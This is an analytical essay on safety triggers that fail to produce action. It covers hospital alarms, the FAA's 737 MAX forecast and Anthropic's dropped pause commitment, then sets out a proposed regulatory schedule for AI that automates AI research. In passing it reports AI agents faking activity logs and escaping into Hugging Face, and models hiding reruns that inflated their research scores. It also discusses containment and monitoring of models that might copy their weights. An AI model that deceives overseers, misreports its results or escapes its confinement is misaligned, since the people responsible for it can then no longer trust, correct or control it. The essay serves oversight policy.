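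Hospitals have become better at acting on triggers. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* reviewed one surgical department's records of patients who had died. The share with an omission, such as unmonitored vital signs or late treatment, was 40% before the hospital introduced its rapid response system in 2012. It fell to 20% afterwards, and to 11% after staff developed the system further in 2016. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in care may explain some of the fall.

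Another hospital partly automated the decision to raise the alarm. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* reports that automatic alerts raised activations from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions. The average patient who triggered a response was sicker than before, so the additional alarms were not simply trivial. Yet the rates of cardiac arrest and death in hospital stayed about the same. Automation can make sure somebody responds, but patients benefit only if the response comes early enough and works.

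### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had sent wrong data to MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 7 November the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive. According to FlightGlobal, the order did not mention MCAS.

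The FAA finished a formal risk analysis on 3 December. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS, even with the order to pilots in force. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

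The FAA could forecast 15 crashes without expecting one soon, because the forecast covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years. That is roughly one crash every two years. Only 387 aircraft were in service by March 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July, so on those assumptions the chance of a crash between December and July was about 1 in 40. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet's life as 45 years, which would lower the yearly risk by a third.

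A 1-in-40 chance of killing nearly 200 people is still high for an airliner, but officials could reassure themselves that the fix would probably arrive before another crash. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing's target date for the fix was 12 April, which turned out to be about a month after the second crash.

The estimate relied heavily on a guess that only one flight crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives an example of how uncertain such figures can be. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, once needed a similar figure for a different aircraft problem. The pilots he consulted gave very different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100.

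There was evidence that the guess was too optimistic. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumed four. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this. But the FAA also had evidence from the first crash. By then, Boeing had delivered about 240 of the aircraft, and the FAA had certified the model only 19 months earlier. At the crash rate in the analysis, a fleet that small had at most a 4% chance of such a crash in that time. The order to pilots should have reduced the risk after the crash, but the analysis made sense only if the order had reduced it a great deal.

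### Why the analysis did not ground the aircraft

The FAA had already taken the minimum step its rules required. The Columbian reports that the agency must issue at least an airworthiness directive when the expected total exceeds 0.02 crashes, and it had issued one in November. The estimate for the MAX was 15.4 crashes, 770 times that level, but the rules had no higher threshold that required a stronger step. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that comparable analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, according to Marco News.

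FAA officials also saw the analysis as serving a different purpose. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency after the crashes, said it was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general broadly agreed about the process, but found that it relied heavily on engineers' judgement and that the FAA had not updated its guidance in over a decade.

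It is unclear whether anyone with the power to ground the fleet considered the number. A review board in Seattle saw it on 11 December. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's most senior safety official, later told investigators that he did not know the details, and the agency refused to tell the House Transportation Committee which FAA leaders had known. In February 2019, Bahrami was still telling members of Congress that the crash was a "one-off" and blaming the pilots.

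Even after the second crash, the United States did not ground the 737 Max immediately. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that FAA engineers noticed similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding. Senior officials waited for more detailed flight data, and the FAA became the last aviation authority in the world to ground the aircraft, three days after the crash. It was reasonable to want better data, since a mistaken grounding would strand passengers and cost airlines a lot of money, but the FAA could have grounded the fleet while it collected the data and lifted the order if the crashes proved unrelated.

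The FAA has since moved faster. After a panel blew out of a different version of the MAX over Portland in January 2024, the agency grounded that version within hours. But the cause was easier to see, and the FAA was acting with 2019 in mind, so this does not prove that its procedures would now catch a less visible danger.

### What became of Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published its first if-then commitments in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set "AI Safety Levels" that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research group GovAI that gives their own views.

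Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Both exceptions were easy to overlook, and many people thought the pause was binding.

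The policy worked when the response was a manageable burden. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards, which includes better protection against theft of the model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that when its tests could not show whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and that it considered the burden reasonable.

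Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing safeguards regardless, but protection strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals, and risk reports every three to six months.

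The company gives several reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade others to act. Its own uncertainty made for a weak public case, and federal politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
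- **Rivals who would not stop.** A pause by one company might let less careful developers take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.
- **Safeguards that no company can build alone.** It cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for weights "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

Ambiguity alone does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, because it had acted under the same uncertainty in May 2025. The next response, however, was likely to be more burdensome. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold requiring a burdensome response. That is a serious problem for any trigger that the developer controls. It can be solved by dropping the response, but also by taking the decision away from the developer.

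The new version also removed a threshold for automated AI research. The old policy's next threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the one above it was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, now defined as compressing two years of progress into one. When a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic no longer commits to making a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

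That same month, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed such a threshold. The change may have been a sincere attempt to focus on the capability that matters most. But the company alone made the decision, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish such an attempt from moving a threshold because a model is close to it.

### GovAI's researchers and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it is better for the company to admit that than to leave in place a promise it would break, or to invoke the exception by arguing that its models added little extra risk. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally, and note that Anthropic has not weakened any existing safeguard.

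Critics reply that Anthropic let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had, so people have less reason to trust its new promises. Even a promise that a company might not keep when tested has some value, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that the risk is too high will not have the same effect if the company carries on.

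They also fear that other developers will cite the change as a reason to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still largely assesses itself, since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their suggestions include minimum spending on the roadmap's goals and mandatory board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

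On balance, version 3.0 is a more honest description of what Anthropic will do, but it is a weaker trigger. If rivals' behaviour makes a lone pause futile, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for such a rule, as Amodei has since done. Anthropic has revised the policy again, clarifying the research threshold in April 2026 and its reporting on individual models in May.

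### Promises nobody made in 2020

Some people who favour a pause argue that the world has already passed the thresholds it would once have set. They say an if-then commitment written in 2020 could well have required a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. They argue that developers should therefore act as if they had made a "retroactive" commitment, and stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and companies have put them in place. In their view, a system that looks dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it did not strictly meet every condition.

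The factual part of the argument is fairly strong. For instance, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The imagined promise is the weak part, because anyone who writes it today knows which behaviours appeared and can pick those. A real author in 2020 would probably have included conditions that still have not been met, and might have chosen a milder response than a pause. That author might also have wrongly assumed that any system able to deceive people would be powerful enough to do enormous damage. Anthropic's experience is a warning, since the thresholds it wrote in 2023 proved far more ambiguous than it expected.

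Even so, a result that would have alarmed people five years ago can come to seem routine. To guard against this, a regulator could ask experts with different views to write down each year which results in the next three years would justify a restriction, then publish the dated lists. The regulator could then point to what the experts actually said, rather than invent past promises. If one of those results occurred and nobody wanted to act, the experts would have to explain whether they had learned something or just got used to the danger.

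### Matching remedies to causes

These cases have several causes in common, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why nothing follows | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms turn out to be false | A ward where calls rarely find a very sick patient | A cheap first response; a second signal before costly ones |
| Officials fear being wrong | The FAA's wait for more data in March 2019 | Action by default unless a named official gives written reasons |
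| The reading never reaches anyone who can act | The FAA's analysis of December 2018 | A deadline, and publication of every crossing |
| Acting is costly for whoever decides | Anthropic's pause | Outside evaluators and a decision-maker without a stake |
| Someone redefines the threshold | Anthropic's threshold for AI research | No loosening once a model is close |

**Alarm fatigue** sets in when people learn that most alarms are false. In the earlier example of six imaginary signals, if danger is present in one check in 100, only about one alarm in 11 from a single signal is real. If the regulator waits for two signals, about one alarm in five is real, so even then the first response has to take little effort. Staff also need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. A nurse who has to justify each call to a senior doctor will make fewer calls.

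**A default** action means that an official who wants to wait has to justify it in writing. After the 737 MAX analysis, a named official would have had to sign a statement that the fleet could keep flying until July, at a 1-in-40 risk of a crash, because 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. Somebody would probably have asked what evidence the FAA had for that claim about crews. HSToday reports that the inspector general has since recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and that the FAA has agreed.

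Written reasons can become a formality, so they should state the official's estimate of the risk, the assumption that matters most, and the evidence that would reverse the decision.

**Deadlines** work only if something happens when they pass, as the long waits under the US Endangered Species Act suggest. For AI, the required safeguards could take effect automatically at the deadline, even if the regulator had not finished its review. The deadline has to fit the hazard. A month may be acceptable for a model still in training, but far too long for one whose developer plans to publish its weights in a week.

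**Outside evaluators** can tell a regulator that a model has crossed a threshold even when the developer would prefer not to know. They should not depend on the developer for their next contract. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations yet exist to review its reports more widely. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

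Governments face the same shortage of experts. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) examined how the FAA assesses risk after an incident. According to The Columbian, the panel found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method, and recommended independent peer review for significant incidents. The FAA would not discuss its December 2018 analysis with the panel, even though Congress had ordered the review. Outside evaluators therefore need both expertise and a legal right to the evidence.

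**Publication** would have made the FAA's forecast much harder to ignore. A regulator could announce every threshold crossing within a week, including any that the developer cannot rule out, and say what it has decided to do. It could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish the fact of the crossing and its decision. But in Britain, where ministers have kept postponing their AI bill, a striking test result can be public without obliging anyone to act. Developers may also test less if every bad result becomes news, so the regulator has to set the testing schedule itself.

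A rule against loosening a threshold should take effect before a model reaches it. If the signal doubles at a steady rate, a reasonable point to start is when a model scores half the threshold, because it is then one doubling away. From then on, the regulator or developer could lower the threshold, but could raise it only for models whose training began after the change, and only once outside evaluators had approved it.

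Some thresholds are wrong, for example because a test may turn out to measure memorised answers, and a strict bar on changing them would lock in the mistake. The regulator could instead allow changes but report results under both the old and new definitions for a year. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, everyone could see that and judge the explanation. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have argued for its new research threshold, but it would have had to keep telling the public whether its models had reached the old one.

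Finally, the people who respond need practice and time. The Nigerian team did not arrive because its members had other work. Once or twice a year, a regulator could send its staff an unannounced test alert reporting an invented result above the threshold, and measure how long the alert takes to reach someone who can sign an order. The test would reveal a missing deputy or an out-of-date phone number before a real result crosses the threshold.

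## A worked example of triggers for AI that automates AI research

This example applies the earlier rules to the risk that AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The limit, the margin and the response times are illustrative assumptions that a real regulator would have to defend.

The worry is a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into stages: more capable models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable models. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon do all of AI research from the claim that progress will then keep speeding up, even with a fixed supply of computing power. The first could be true without the second if experiments need so much computing power that extra researchers, human or artificial, make little difference. But the first alone would shorten the time between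 new models, and so the time a regulator has to respond.

### What the evidence shows so far

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

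*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

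Models do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one they had never seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for the technique's slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played down the reruns.

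Two newer models did not fully match the published method, even though they had probably seen it in training. Carrying out ideas was therefore a bottleneck, in addition to coming up with them.

Other tests of judgement agree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. When Epoch tried six models on its own office work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

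These findings are compatible with METR's. Much of AI research is well-defined programming, which models can speed up while people still choose what to try. Epoch's test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that models would have scored far worse a year earlier. A trigger is most useful at this stage, when the hazard is growing quickly but has probably not fully arrived.

### From a limit to two thresholds

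Suppose the limit is 160 hours, a working month. A model at that level would complete half of the month-long tasks in the test by itself. The example assumes that it could then run so much of a developer's research that an outside authority could no longer reliably slow the process, though no experiment has shown that the danger starts at 160 hours.

The response-time formula halves the limit once for every doubling that fits into the response time. If a government has no powers and needs 18 months to pass a law, the signal doubles five times while it waits:

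160 / 2⁵ = 5 hours

Models passed 5 hours in early 2026. If a regulator has a standing power it can use within two months, the threshold is about 109 hours.

Neither figure allows for measurement error. With a σ of 0.5, the margin formula divides both by about 2.3, which lowers them to 2.2 hours for starting a new law and 48 hours for using a standing power. When the measured horizon is 48 hours, there is about a 5% chance that the true horizon is already above 109 hours.

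If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 48 hours around the middle of February 2027 and the 160-hour limit in late August. A government that started work on a law in December 2026 would have it in June 2028, when the horizon would be about 950 hours on the same trend, roughly six times the limit.

All of this depends on the assumed limit and doubling time. A seven-month doubling time is close to the older trend. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The thresholds in this table include the margin for error.

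| Limit | Doubling time | Start a new law at | Use a standing power at | Time from 27 hours to using the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 3.6 months | 0.5 hours | 12 hours | Already passed |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 3 hours | 14 hours | Already passed |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 3.6 months | 2.2 hours | 48 hours | 3 months |
| 160 hours | 7 months | 12 hours | 58 hours | 8 months |
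| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 3.6 months | 27 hours | 600 hours | 16 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7 months | 148 hours | 720 hours | 33 months |

The date for using a standing power varies by years across the rows, mostly because of the limit. The case for creating the power varies much less. In five of the six rows, a government without the power should already have started legislating or should start now. Only someone who expects both a high limit and a return to slower growth can justify waiting, and then for about 17 months.

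Growth could also speed up again. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the 48-hour threshold would drop to about 33 hours, and models would reach it in two weeks.

### How far to trust the reading

The margin for measurement error may be too small. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound, which is the one that matters for safety, implies a σ of about 0.87. That would lower the threshold for a standing power from 48 to 26 hours, just below the November reading. METR's newer tasks were meant to measure strong models better, so the error may have shrunk, but a regulator would need to see the new interval before relying on the 48-hour threshold.

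Part of the uncertainty comes from the people who attempted the tasks, because METR rates a task by how long skilled people take to finish it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would use up the whole margin and leave no room for ordinary noise.

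ErnestScribbler also finds that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to the latest reading, 27 hours would become 35 to 40, and the time left before the horizon reaches 48 hours would fall from three months to between one and two. The doubling time changes less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly regularly with length. Nobody knows yet whether there is another flat stretch between 27 and 160 hours. If there is, models could cross it in a single release.

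The published figures also cover only public models. If a developer's unreleased models are three months ahead, they have already reached 48 hours. The regulator therefore has to test the models that companies use internally.

Some critics think the test exaggerates the hazard instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. By Naam's ratios, AI had an 80% success rate on tasks about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, whereas the projection was 26.7 hours. The comparison uses an extrapolated horizon rather than one METR measured, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. But if Naam is broadly right, 160 hours on tidy test tasks corresponds to much less ability in real research, and the 2,000-hour rows in the table are more realistic.

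A trigger based on time horizon also has to state which success rate it uses, because the rate makes a large difference to the result. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

### Adding a second signal and an incident trigger

A time horizon measures what a model can do alone on a test. The second signal should show how much of the research inside the companies is done by AI. Nobody has a standard way to measure that share, so the example uses how much AI speeds up research instead.

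Asking staff is the easiest way to estimate the speed-up, but it is a poor method. METR (2026) concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

An experiment gives better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also used a task with an obvious score. But a regulator could repeat the same task with each new model and track the trend.

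In the example, a speed-up of 1.5 triggers an early warning and a speed-up of 2 is enough to restrict a model. The second figure matches Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one. METR's assessment shows why the wording has to be exact. If progress has doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI's own contribution is a speed-up of between 1.5 and 2, which would trigger the early warning but might not reach the main threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, reads Anthropic's policy differently and thinks the company has already crossed its threshold. The range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either view.

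The two signals are also less independent than they look, because METR's public case for the doubling relies heavily on an index built from benchmark scores. A fault that affects benchmarks in general would distort both signals, so the fixed-task experiment is a more useful second check.

The incident trigger covers events that would not show up in either number. It fires if a model, without staff approval, starts or changes a training run, copies its own weights, or acts outside the environment its developer confined it to. The developer has three days to report the incident to the regulator. Misreported research results are not on the list because both models in Epoch's main test inflated theirs, so including them would make the trigger fire all the time. The regulator should instead track how often models misreport results and act if the rate rises.

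### The complete schedule

| Trigger | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon reaches 2.2 hours | A bill that gives a regulator the powers below | The responsible minister | When the law is in force |
| Horizon reaches 24 hours, or AI speeds up research 1.5 times | Monthly tests that include internal models; full records to the regulator; no loosening of thresholds | Automatic | After two rounds of tests below both figures |
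| Horizon reaches 48 hours and the speed-up is at least 1.5, or the speed-up alone reaches 2 | The model may not work on more capable models until outside testers have passed the developer's containment and monitoring | Automatic, unless the head of the regulator signs an exemption of up to 30 days | When the safeguards pass |
| Horizon reaches 109 hours, or the safeguards fail | Halt to AI-run research and to training of more capable models | The head of the regulator, with the agreement of the cyber-defence agency | After 30 days, unless both renew it |
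| A listed incident | Report within three days; the regulator can go straight to either of the last two responses | The head of the regulator | When the cause is fixed |

The early warning triggers at half the main threshold. An exemption lasts at most 30 days because the signal grows by about a fifth in that time. In 90 days it would grow by more than three quarters.

To respond within two months, the regulator has to test every month, and test any new model before its developer uses it for research. Up to a month can pass before the next test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time for one evaluation at one to two weeks or more, which leaves about two weeks to make a decision and enforce it. The regulator also needs a deputy who can sign when the head is away.

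In the EU, the AI Office could act as the regulator and the Commission could sign the orders. Britain and the United States have no equivalent, so they are still at the first row.

### What the schedule would have done since March 2025

The replay uses METR's published readings in the order they appeared. The readings for o3 and Grok 4 come from tdo's post, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR.

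| Date | Reading or event | Trigger | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | None | EU duties for these models were five months away |
| April to July 2025 | o3: 1 hour 32 minutes; Grok 4: 1 hour 50 minutes | None | No change in the EU |
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes | Start a new law | EU duties took effect, without enforcement powers |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 4 hours 50 minutes | No new trigger | New York's governor signed the RAISE Act; SB 53 applied from January |
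| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours | No new trigger | California relied on thresholds that developers write themselves |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: beyond METR's reliable range | Unclear | The King's Speech contained no AI bill |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents escape and enter Hugging Face | Incident | American states demanded information; EU enforcement powers began in August |
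| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours; progress at Anthropic about twice as fast | Early warning on both signals | The White House Accord, signed in September, had set no threshold |

The first trigger fires in August 2025, when the horizon passes the threshold by about five minutes. A law begun then would be in force in February 2027, just as the horizon was expected to reach 48 hours, so the schedule would barely have worked.

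But a regulator in August 2025 would not have known that horizons would soon double every 3.6 months. Using the seven-month trend, it would have set the first threshold at 12 hours and waited until Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026. Its law would arrive in August 2027, about when the trend reaches 160 hours, leaving no safety margin. A regulator that plans around the long-run trend should also calculate thresholds for a doubling time half as long, and use those unless acting early would be very expensive.

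The May 2026 reading failed in a different way. METR added Mythos Preview but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the public series then had no new figures until November. At the later growth rate, the signal would have more than tripled during that gap. METR says its capacity is limited and that it doesn't promise to cover every model, and at one point its list of unmeasured models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An independent non-profit is entitled to skip a model, but a legal trigger can't depend on tests that may not happen. A regulator would have to pay for regular tests and for harder tasks.

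The readings are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its tasks twice. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of 33 models on a larger task set, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. The November reading comes from another set with much longer tasks, so some of the growth since February could reflect the change of test. Before moving a threshold, a regulator should run several older models on every new set and report their results on both the old and new sets.

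Forecasts gave some warning, but people misjudged them at the time. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the reading for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative. The November figure for public models was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

A long time horizon also doesn't make a model dangerous on its own. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that people attempting them lack the background an experienced employee would have, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's day of work. A model with a 200-hour horizon might do no harm under close supervision, and a weaker one could do a great deal if it controlled a training run. The main response is therefore to restrict what a developer may use the model for, and to lift the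 restriction when the safeguards pass, whatever the model's score.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule that does not depend on a forecast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on AI-driven research among five principles for legislation. A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, while allowing the everyday uses of AI that companies have relied on for years.

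Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on better models. It has also delayed a training run. That directly postpones the next model, while the 14-day wait only limits how the company uses the latest one.

Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models lead to a system that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. Six of Amodei's legal waits would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, and objects that it won't adopt even the longer wait unless its competitors do. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

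Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. A developer can keep working with its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as the old one, the figure from METR's pilot. The developer then loses about six days of progress during a 14-day wait and about 40 during a 90-day wait. Over six waits, the loss is 37 days if each wait lasts 14 days, or eight months if each lasts 90. The speedup from one model to the next is probably less than 1.8 times, which would make the delay even shorter.

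The 14-day wait, then, does almost nothing to slow progress. It gives outside testers time for one evaluation before the model starts work on its successor, but not time for a regulator to act on the result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cover the two-month response time in the schedule. It would also help where the thresholds can't, when a model jumps from 27 hours to beyond the limit in one release, because the developer could not use that model for research until the regulator had seen the result.

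Amodei opposes stopping as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Häggström answers that the danger is too great for a slight slowdown to matter. They disagree mainly about how likely disaster is, and a waiting period can't settle that. For someone who thinks disaster is likely, the proposal's useful feature is the agency's power to extend the wait.

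David Sacks, the Trump adviser, attacked the plan from the other side as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He was charging that a leading company wants rules that would protect its position. Mandatory testing and evaluators would indeed burden a small rival more than a company of Anthropic's size. The waiting period fits this charge less well, because it applies to whoever has the most capable model. A competitor that was catching up could keep using its own models for research while the leader waited.

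The proposal still doesn't set a number for "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements. A regulator could require a wait whenever a model's time horizon is at least 1.5 times that of the developer's last model to complete one. Small improvements would then count cumulatively towards the threshold. At the current pace, a developer would reach it about every two months, so with a 60-day wait it would nearly always have a model on hold, and with a 90-day wait the waits would overlap.
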